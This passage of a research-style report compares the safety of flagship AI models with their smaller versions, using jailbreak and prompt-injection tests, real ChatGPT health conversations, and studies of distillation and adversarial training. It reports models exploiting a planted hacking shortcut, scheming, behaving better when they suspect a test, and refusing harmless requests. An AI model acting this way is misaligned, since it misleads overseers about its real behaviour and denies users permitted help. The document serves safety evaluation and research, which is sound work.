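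The table can also miss unsafe replies, because a reply counts as a success if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. For example, a message confirming that a suicidal customer's phone line will close on Friday contains nothing forbidden, so such a test could count it as safe. This may partly explain why Luna scored 97.7% on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests for users under 18 but failed almost a quarter of the criteria in Mock and colleagues' test, which also penalises a chatbot for not asking about a danger.

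OpenAI has since tested for that kind of failure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship, improved significantly on them. OpenAI did not publish this result for the two cheaper GPT-6 models, so anyone choosing between the three can't use its published results to compare them on this test.

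### GPT-6 under attack

In the GPT-6 line, Sol is now the mid-priced model instead of the flagship, and Luna is still the cheapest. OpenAI tested all three models against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which it had made by telling other models to break earlier GPT versions. The table shows the percentage of requests each model handled safely with production filters off. The first row covers severe biology requests from a separate test without these jailbreaks.

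| Requests | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology, ordinary test | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Severe biology, jailbreak | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| High-risk biology, jailbreak | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe violence, jailbreak | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Moderate violence, jailbreak | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Hacking, jailbreak | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The first two rows show that models with scores near 100% can still differ in safety. The three models score within 1.3 points of one another on the ordinary biology test, but under attack Luna scores 25 points lower than Astra. A buyer who saw only the first row would conclude that the cheapest version was as safe as the flagship. OpenAI replaced an older set of its own tests because its models had come too close to perfect scores.

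This is the clearest evidence in OpenAI's documents that a smaller version can be easier to attack than the flagship. The gaps on biology are too large to be due to chance. Pal found a gap of only four points between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Flash, but Pal used published jailbreak templates, whereas OpenAI's attackers had tuned theirs to GPT models.

The models don't always rank in order of price. Luna beat Sol by almost eight points on hacking, and their margins of error don't overlap. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. In a separate test, Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions and Astra refused 2.2%. That difference is large enough to annoy some users, but it is small compared with the gaps in the table.

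The same scores can't show whether GPT-6 Luna is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous generation. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks, but OpenAI built those attacks to defeat models of that generation, so a low score doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is less safe than GPT-6 Luna.

In some tests of models that act on their own, the cheaper version behaved better. OpenAI gave models hard hacking problems with a planted shortcut that they should have left alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%, while none of the GPT-6 models tried. Luna may have tried less often only because it was worse at hacking and missed the shortcut more often.

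### Anthropic's three 5.5 models

Anthropic (2026) summarizes its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5. As a coding agent, Haiku refused 84.3% of harmful requests, Sonnet 85.2% and Opus 81.0%. The test ran 61 harmful requests ten times each, so the gap between Haiku and Opus is equivalent to about two of the 61. Of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Haiku refused 82.6%, and Sonnet and Opus each refused 79.5%. Haiku also helped with 98.9% of the permitted coding requests, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

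Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku and 1.0% against Opus. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, they succeeded against Haiku 24.4% of the time. The overall rate for the previous small model, Haiku 4.5, was 83.2%, so a company would gain much more protection against prompt injection by moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 than by then moving up to Opus.

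The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another model searched for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and agreeing too readily. Opus did better than Sonnet on most of the eight. But Sonnet did better than Opus on MASK, another honesty test, which measures whether a model will state something it otherwise treats as false when somebody pressures it.

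Developers also test their smaller models less thoroughly. OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 would break its content policies in everyday ChatGPT use, but only for the Sol version. Anthropic used automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, but skipped trials with human experts because the model isn't among the most capable. Lighter testing is reasonable for weapons, where the danger comes from capability, but less so for everyday conversations, because the cheaper model may be the one most customers use.

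A safety score can depend more on the test than on the model. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, but the average across all 20 models was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A developer could make the same model look safe or unsafe by publishing only one of those two results.

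### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Companies have less reason to choose flattering tests for a rival's models than for their own. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. The results are now dated, but they include two reasoning models that OpenAI had launched together, o3 and the cheaper o4-mini.

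According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more often with misuse, such as requests for drug recipes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* was more favorable, reporting that both o3 and o4-mini performed in line with Anthropic's own models. The two reports are compatible, because a model can be weak on misuse and still do reasonably well on the tests overall.

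OpenAI (2025) found that o3 and o4-mini both resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. On scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim or deceives the people it works for, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. OpenAI's cheaper model, o4-mini, therefore did worse than its larger one, while Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 4, did better than its larger one. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, since each company knew its own models far better than its rival's.

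### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. More capable models seem to recognise tests more often, which could make a flagship model look safer than it is.

OpenAI had several models redo about 50,000 internal coding tasks and searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs in 2.56% of tasks, GPT-6 Sol in 4.76%, and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the three, in 8.83%. When several models originally did the tasks as real work, the rate was 0.75%. OpenAI acknowledges that this suspicion limits what its alignment tests can show.

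Suspicion doesn't always explain a good result. In OpenAI's coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol received about 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 37% when OpenAI left out every task in which any of the three models voiced suspicion, but this check can't rule out suspicion that a model didn't voice.

Small models can notice tests too. The Decoder reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. But Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests, which tempted models to commit blackmail and other serious crimes. It explained that Haiku 4.5 had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and that it suspected the model recognised them even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku 4.5 may have done better in the other tests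 partly because it recognised those too.

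## Evidence from real ChatGPT conversations

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers or developers chose what each model would see. Real users ask about their own problems, and the product often picks which model answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, graded replies that ChatGPT had already given to real people's health questions. GPT-5-mini's conversations looked riskier than those of the flagship model, GPT-5, but the two models had answered different questions.

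### Grading 15,555 conversations about health

The researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each person downloaded their whole ChatGPT history, and a program on their own device removed names and email addresses before they uploaded it. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026 and recorded which model had replied. Of these conversations, 15,555 were about health.

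An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each health reply along with the exchanges just before it. It rated how likely the reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and how good its warnings were, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

Most conversations did well, with a median score of 6, but the share that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT suggested diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. Conversations about managing a condition were high-risk 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for those about general health information.

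These figures measure risk as rated by the judge, not actual harm. Nobody knows, for example, whether the user with anaemia put off seeing a doctor. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations and found a specific failure in all 128 that the judge had marked as high-risk, which suggests that the judge raised few false alarms. The check didn't measure how many dangerous replies the judge had missed.

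### The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini

To compare models, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the 14,420 conversations in which a single model gave all the replies. Depending on the country, 30.1% to 40.6% of GPT-5-mini's conversations were high-risk, compared with 19.0% to 24.3% of GPT-5's. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of any model in all four countries. They also describe GPT-4o-mini as riskier than its flagship, but they plot its results only for India and Brazil and give no figures for it in the text. GPT-4o-mini had fewer than 25 conversations in each of the other two countries.

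A gap of at least six points in every country is hard to dismiss as chance, but the mini model may have been used for harder conversations. ChatGPT could move people to a mini model when they reached a usage limit, so many of them never chose it. Suppose a woman asks GPT-5 whether vitamin tablets expire. Later that week her baby has a fever, and she asks about it until she reaches her limit, so GPT-5-mini answers her next question. If harder conversations reach the mini model this way, it will tend to look riskier even if both models would have given identical replies.

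The type of account could matter too. Free accounts had tighter limits than paid ones, and people who can't afford a subscription may also find it harder to see a doctor, and so bring ChatGPT more serious problems. OpenAI dropped the limit on texts from free accounts in August 2026, six months after the donated histories end, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. The mix of people on mini models may have changed since then.

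The length of the conversations is another problem, because each one takes the score of its worst reply. If every reply has the same chance *q* of being high-risk, independently of the others, then for a conversation with *n* replies:

chance of a high-risk conversation = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 5%, a conversation with four replies has an 18.5% chance of being high-risk, and one with eight replies has a 33.7% chance. Two equally safe models could therefore produce rates close to the real ones for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini if the mini model's conversations were twice as long.

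We don't know whether these conversations were longer, because the paper doesn't give lengths by model. If they were shorter, the true gap is larger than it looks. Adjusting for length could also overcorrect, since a user may keep asking because the answer was poor.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mainly checked whether the trend across generations held up. The models stayed in the same order after they accounted for topic and country, though it isn't clear whether this check included the mini models. They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 among people who had used both, but didn't report the same comparison for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They didn't adjust for length or account type, and they acknowledge that people who end up on a mini model are "self-selected".

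The result is consistent with mini models being less safe, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the model. A smaller gap would be stronger evidence if it came from a test that gave both models the same conversations.

### Newer flagships also looked riskier

The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in every country, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same rate. The table shows the first model in that series and the last two flagships in the study.

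| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.2 had as few as 30 conversations in a country, so its improvement is uncertain. In India, the flagship GPT-5.1's rate was within about a percentage point of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's rate there must be 30.1%, the lowest of its four, because in the other three countries GPT-5.1's rate was above 30.1% and GPT-5-mini's was higher still.

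This trend has better support than the size comparison. Among the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, 19.0% of the GPT-5 conversations were high-risk, compared with 27.8% of the GPT-5.1 conversations. Comparing the same people removes fixed differences between users, such as nationality or a chronic illness, but not changes in what they asked.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) compared each person's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. Conversations about emotional wellbeing were high-risk more than twice as often as those about general health information, so this shift could make later models look worse and explain part of the rise since GPT-3.5. It is a weaker explanation for the nine-point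 rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, because OpenAI released those models only three months apart.

The trend doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's finding that newer models handle people in crisis much better, because the two studies measured different things. A model can stop endorsing delusions and still fail to tell someone with chest pain to see a doctor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less, answer more and keep people talking for longer. If conversations got longer, scoring each one by its worst reply would also raise the rate. On this evidence, a company can't assume that a newer model will give safer health advice.

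### Dangers from earlier conversations

The comparison of models also misses much of the risk that depends on the user's circumstances. The judge rescored the replies in 5,657 conversations, this time with a profile of what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first scored as low-risk were now scored as high-risk. In one, a user asked how to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting. The advice seemed fine without the profile, but the profile showed that the user had had surgery on their small intestine.

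The high-risk rate changed most for fitness conversations, rising by 26 to 30 points. The size comparison used the original scores, without the profiles, so it doesn't show whether mini models miss more of these dangers than flagships do. ChatGPT also may not always have had the information in the profiles, since that depends on what its memory feature had kept.

### The same model in a test and in an app

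Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that software uses to send it requests. Most people use an app, which can add hidden instructions, filters and memory, and can switch between models. A lab comparison of a smaller and a larger model may therefore not match the responses people get in the app.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways. The researchers took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and signs of mania, and had another language model play the user for 20 exchanges. For the website tests, research assistants pasted each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants then marked good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The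 table gives the average total of these ratings per reply.

| Model | Bad behaviour, API | Bad behaviour, website | Good behaviour, API | Good behaviour, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much better on the website than through the API. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, but with 14 conversations in each setting, that difference could be chance. GPT-4o's total for bad behaviour was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times on the website, so testing only through the API would have made GPT-5's advantage look about twice as large. The gap between a flagship model and its mini version could shift just as much between the API and the website, in either direction.

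The date of a test can matter even more. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good when tested through the API in August 2025. In October, it showed more good behaviour than bad on the same 14 openings and under the same model name. Kirgis and colleagues used API versions that OpenAI provides to match ChatGPT, and OpenAI can update those versions without changing the name.

Researchers who test an app may not know which model they will get. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to extract harmful content from ChatGPT 60 times through the API and 60 times through the website. They succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% on the website. The API model was GPT-5.3-chat. On the website, their free account got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%. Some conversations began on the flagship and switched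 to the mini model partway through.

An app that ran mostly on a mini model resisted attack better than a larger model did without the app. The app's filters and instructions could explain that, or GPT-5.3-mini could be harder to attack. Steel and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. The effect of an app also depends on who built it. Google's app gave no such advantage, with attacks succeeding 67% of the time there and 62% through the API.

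Transluce compared the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their consumer apps, using special access from the three companies. Apart from showing banners that point to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. That fits the small difference Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-5 in their audit. It doesn't rule out the large difference they found for GPT-4o, because the older models were no longer in the apps when Transluce ran its tests.

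Tests also differ from real use when they rely on simulated users. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in real chats and sent Transluce the anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Language may also matter, because an English-only test would miss many of the more personal conversations. In the Indian histories, 69% of the conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves were in English, compared with 89% of those in which they asked for a task to be done.

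The phone company would buy access through the API and add its own instructions, so its chatbot wouldn't have the ChatGPT app's banners or any filters specific to that app. An API test is closer to how the company's chatbot would run than the donated conversations are, but only if the test includes the company's own instructions and filters.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be to replay the donated conversations, giving GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the same messages and grading both sets of replies. Moore and colleagues did this with other conversation histories in DelusionEval. A replay removes the differences between users, but it can't show how a person would have reacted to a different reply.

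A stronger study would randomly assign live conversations to the two models. Transluce points out that controlled comparison is difficult outside a simulation because no two real users have the same conversation. Random assignment solves this problem because, with enough conversations, both models receive nearly the same mix of people, topics and emergencies.

A randomized experiment would assign each new chat to either the flagship model or the smaller model from the same generation. The assigned model would answer for the whole chat, and both models would have the same instructions, filters and memory. If memory carried over between chats, the experiment would have to assign each person to one model throughout, so that one model's bad advice couldn't affect the other's results. Graders would score the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and clinicians would check a sample. The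 analysis would include chats that people abandoned after one reply, so any difference in chat length would be an effect of the model and would need no correction.

A large developer could collect enough conversations for such a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between high-risk rates of 20% and 25%, the study would need about 1,100 health conversations per model, each from a different person. Health made up 7.7% of the donated conversations, so finding that many would take roughly 14,000 chats per model. Conversations about suicide are much rarer, so a study of those would have to be far larger.

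The main objection is ethical, because random assignment would give some people in distress the less safe model. Developers may already run such comparisons. Steel and colleagues suspect that these trials partly explain why their account received different models. A safety study could refer anyone who showed signs of crisis to a human, count those referrals in the results, and stop early if one model was clearly doing worse. It would still measure only how risky the replies were judged to be, unless the researchers also asked volunteers what they did with the advice and whether it hurt them.

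## Why a smaller version might behave less safely

A smaller version might overlook a suicidal customer because it can't understand hints, in which case extra safety training may not help much, or because its developer trained it carelessly, which the next update could fix. Researchers have tested several possible causes of less safe behavior, mostly on open models that are probably much smaller than a commercial mini version. Other causes are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

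### Missing a danger that the user only hints at

The simplest explanation is that small models are worse at drawing inferences. The phone company's customer never mentions suicide, so a chatbot has to infer the risk from the lost job, the sleepless nights and the credit for their sister. If this explanation is right, small models should do nearly as well as large ones when a user states a danger outright, but worse when the user only hints at it.

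*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models identified explicitly harmful sentences more accurately than sentences that only implied harm. That result doesn't show whether the difference is larger in smaller models.

Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) compared models of different sizes in *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification*. They collected posts from public mental health datasets and had GPT-3.5 write safe, borderline and unsafe versions of each. The unsafe versions fell into six categories, such as suicide and self-harm, violence, and illegal weapons. Four Llama models, all in 4-bit form, then had to identify the unsafe texts and name the category of each. The table shows how often they named the correct category.

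| Model | No examples in the prompt | A few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3B | 29.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 8B | 43.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama 70B | 58.2% | 73.5% |

Accuracy rises with size in both columns, and Qwen2.5 models followed almost the same pattern. But the 1B model's zero is suspicious, because random guessing among six categories would be right about one time in six. The model may have called every text safe, or failed to answer in the required form. With examples, it got every suicide text right but averaged only about 1% on the other five categories, for an overall average of 17.6%. It probably labelled almost everything as suicide. Some of the gap between small and large models may therefore come from trouble following the task's instructions rather than from failure to recognise danger.

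Pinzuti and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1B model, training it a little further on labelled texts. Its average accuracy on the three categories with the most data reached 86%, compared with 83.5% for the 70B model given a few examples. They didn't fine-tune the 70B model, so the comparison favours the 1B model. But on suicide and self-harm, the category that matters most here, the fine-tuned 1B model scored 81% and the 70B model 95%.

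A fine-tuned DistilBERT, an older and far smaller language model, averaged about 84% on the same three categories. A model that simple is unlikely to be reasoning about a person's situation, so a model can probably do well on the test by recognising typical wording. GPT-3.5 was also instructed to put explicit signs of danger into the unsafe texts. The study is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to spot explicit danger, but weak evidence about whether it can spot danger that is only hinted at.

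### Noticing a danger without acting on it

A model may detect a danger and still not act on it. Mock and colleagues examined this in SAFE-Teen, using nine chatbots that save the reasoning they write before each reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the reasoning at the point where a safety criterion first applied. It recorded whether the reasoning identified the risk and which steps the chatbot planned to take.

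| Reasoning before the reply | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the risk | 66% |
| Noticed the risk but did not plan every required step | 58% |
| Noticed the risk and planned every required step | 14% |

Identifying the risk made little difference without a full plan. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but the chatbot deliberately skipped or postponed a required step, and 68% of those replies failed. The chatbots almost always did this because the teenager had refused help. One decided against suggesting counselling because the user had already turned it down. The phone company's chatbot could make the same choice if the customer said they were fine and just wanted the line closed.

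The chatbots rarely overlooked a detail completely. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning in 69% of cases, mentioned it without identifying a risk in 30%, and left it out in 1%. After the teenager had fully disclosed the problem, they treated the detail as a concern in 89% of cases. In the 30%, the chatbots noted the detail but failed to infer the risk, as the first explanation predicts.

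These figures don't show that planning causes good replies. The cases where a chatbot noticed the risk may have been easier, and the written reasoning may leave out part of what shaped the reply. The nine chatbots also don't include a flagship and its smaller version from the same generation. A smaller version could do worse because it notices less, plans less or fails to carry out its plan, and nobody has measured which.

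### A blurred line between refusing and complying

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in them that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will comply with. Perhaps a small model has less capacity to represent this difference, so disguising a harmful request is enough to make its activations look like those of a request the model will comply with.

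Pal tested this on the 3.8B Phi-3.5-mini and the 0.5B Qwen2.5, using 120 pairs of examples in which the model refused or complied. Pal reduced each example's activations to two numbers, then found the line that best separated the two groups. The distance between the groups is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the groups' averages ÷ typical spread within a group

*d* fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on disguised ones for Phi-3.5-mini, and from 1.58 to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a single cut-off would correctly sort about 98% of Phi's disguised examples but only 57% of Qwen's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

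The result fits the explanation, but it covers only two models, made by different developers. The labels came from the models' own behaviour, and Qwen gave muddled replies to almost a third of the disguised requests. Bad labels alone would make Qwen's two groups look closer together. Phi-3.5-mini is also small, yet it separated the groups clearly, which suggests that a few billion parameters can be enough to do so. Pal proposes comparing it with Llama-3.2-3B, which is nearly the same size but complied with disguised requests about twice as often.

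Two other studies raise some doubt about how much the internal pattern reveals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, studied compressed models, some of which refused far less often than their originals. Yet the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had barely moved in any of them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that activations shifted along the refusal direction but behaviour stayed the same. Neither study measured exactly what Pal measured, but both give reason not to assume that a pattern in the activations causes a model's behaviour.

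### Safety training that does less for small models

Another possibility is that small models learn less from each safety example. In that case, larger size alone would offer little protection, and the safety gap between small and large models would appear once developers trained them to resist attacks.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, which answer a fixed question such as whether an email is spam, and this made wrong answers easy to recognise. The main attack added ten tokens of seemingly meaningless text to the input and kept adjusting them until the answer changed. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid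 counting its ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

Before any safety training, size was an unreliable guide:

- On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, a 6.7B model was easier to attack than one with about 124 million parameters.
- On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

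Qwen2.5's chat models had already been through safety training, and there the larger ones resisted attacks on harmful questions consistently better.

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks dropped from above 90% to below 20%. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

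Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took more computation, so the smaller models reached it with less computation overall. This suggests that a developer who gives every size the same safety examples will end up with a less resistant small model. Chang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since identical safety training produced fewer refusals at 150 million parameters than at 1 billion. A developer who instead used the same amount of computation on each size could give the small model many more examples and might close the gap.

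Larger classifiers' advantage can't come entirely from learning more per example. Where they were already harder to attack before adversarial training, the training preserved their lead but didn't widen it.

Model size also mattered when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues trained the Pythia models against attack strings at the end of the input, then moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted the attack well when the string came at the beginning. In one test, however, small models gained more than large ones from training against a weak attack that used random text.

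### When attackers spend more too

A developer's extra training may not help for long if attackers also increase their efforts. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, depending on how much the defender had spent on adversarial training. The relationship has roughly this form:

attacker's computation = *k* × (defender's computation)ˢ

Here *k* is a constant for each model size, and *s* was below 1 for every size studied. If *s* were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled the training would only double the attacker's costs, so the attacker would gain an advantage if both sides quadrupled their spending.

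Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. A smaller version would lack that advantage. It also takes less compute to attack, because the attacker has to run the model on every attempt.

These experiments are more relevant to deliberate attacks than to conversations with customers in distress. The strongest attack also requires access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed commercial model don't have. Still, the results on unfamiliar attacks suggest a problem for any small model, since no developer can train it on every situation it will encounter.

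### Distillation can pass on skill without caution

Many small models are trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. This may pass on the larger model's skills more reliably than its caution. *Ministral 3* reports that each model size got its own post-training after distillation, so these commercial models don't depend on imitation alone. But if distillation weakens caution, the later training has more to correct.

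*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether student models pick up knowledge and refusals equally well from a teacher model. The researchers gave some teachers extra benchmark knowledge and trained others to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The benchmark gains reached the students through all four kinds of training data, including one that contained only number sequences written by the teacher. The refusals transferred weakly when students learned from the teacher's text, and much more strongly when they learned from its probabilities for each next word. Mistral distils from its parent model's predictions, which is closer to learning from probabilities. However, the refusals in this study were tied to an artificial trigger, and ordinary caution may transfer differently.

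Training a smaller model to copy a safe "teacher" model's refusals can even make the smaller model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three smaller models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then tested them on a different set of prompts. The teacher complied with only 3.1% of the test prompts.

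| Student | Before | After copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change for Llama could be chance, but the other two rises persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. They attribute part of the loss of safety to long, nuanced replies that discuss a dangerous topic without giving harmful help. An LLM judge classified about a third of the teacher's replies this way. A small student may learn to discuss the topic without learning to withhold harmful help. When the researchers removed those replies, the students lost less safety, and some ended up safer than they started. Larger students had the same problem, with the rate rising by 6.8 points for Gemma-3-12B and 8.4 for Llama-2-13B.

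*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Models trained on its safe answers still produced harmful ones, apparently because the reasoning that led to those answers had flaws, such as not considering safety. Removing every example with such a flaw would have left 6.6% of the data.

### How much of the damage comes from the teacher

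Students can also become less safe when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained student models of 2B to 3B parameters on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the same safety-trained models on the same data without a teacher. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests on the benchmark where distillation did the most damage.

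| Student | Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher reduced safety as much as distillation did. This seems to be mainly because further training on harmless material weakens earlier safety training. Only the Llama result in the table suggests that the teacher made safety clearly worse.

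The format of the training text also mattered. All the figures above come from training in the chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out, Gemma's rate rose only to 19.2% and Qwen's stayed at 17.8%, though Llama's still reached 29.8%. They attribute the damage mainly to the format used to train the student. But when the Llama student used the chat format and its teacher did not, the rate was 13.4%, so using the format for both models seems to matter more than using it for either one alone.

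Training in the chat format also moved the student's refusal direction and made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart in its activations. In one respect, this is better evidence for the blurred-line explanation than Pal's probe, because it comes from comparing the same model before and after training. It also suggests that training can blur the line even when the model's size stays the same.

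Distillation can make a model less safe by some measures and safer by others. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled versions were about two percentage points less accurate at identifying risky content and refused slightly less often, but they gave fewer harmful replies. Further safety training then raised their accuracy on risky content from 74.0% to 83.1% and cut their rate of harmful replies from 3.1% to 1.6%.

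A student can also pick up caution from its teacher. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people and another to avoid them. They then trained smaller students on each copy's correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions. Finally, they tested the students as agents that had to choose between completing a task and avoiding harm to people. A 7B Qwen student avoided the harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, compared with 31.0% after learning from the risk-accepting one.

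The two teachers' answers looked like ordinary homework solutions and differed only in small choices of wording, at about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the two 7B students shrank by 29%. They also tried safety training after distillation. Fine-tuning on example answers made the students less cautious, while training on rankings of better and worse replies made them more cautious but didn't erase the teacher's influence. However, the students showed no consistent difference on tests of harmful requests, and a second pair of teachers had a weaker effect. A cautious flagship may therefore make a smaller model more cautious in general without teaching it to refuse the same requests.

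### Quantisation and pruning

Compression could also make a model less cautious without visibly reducing its ability. The evidence comes from comparing a model with its compressed copy, so the two don't differ in developer, generation or training.

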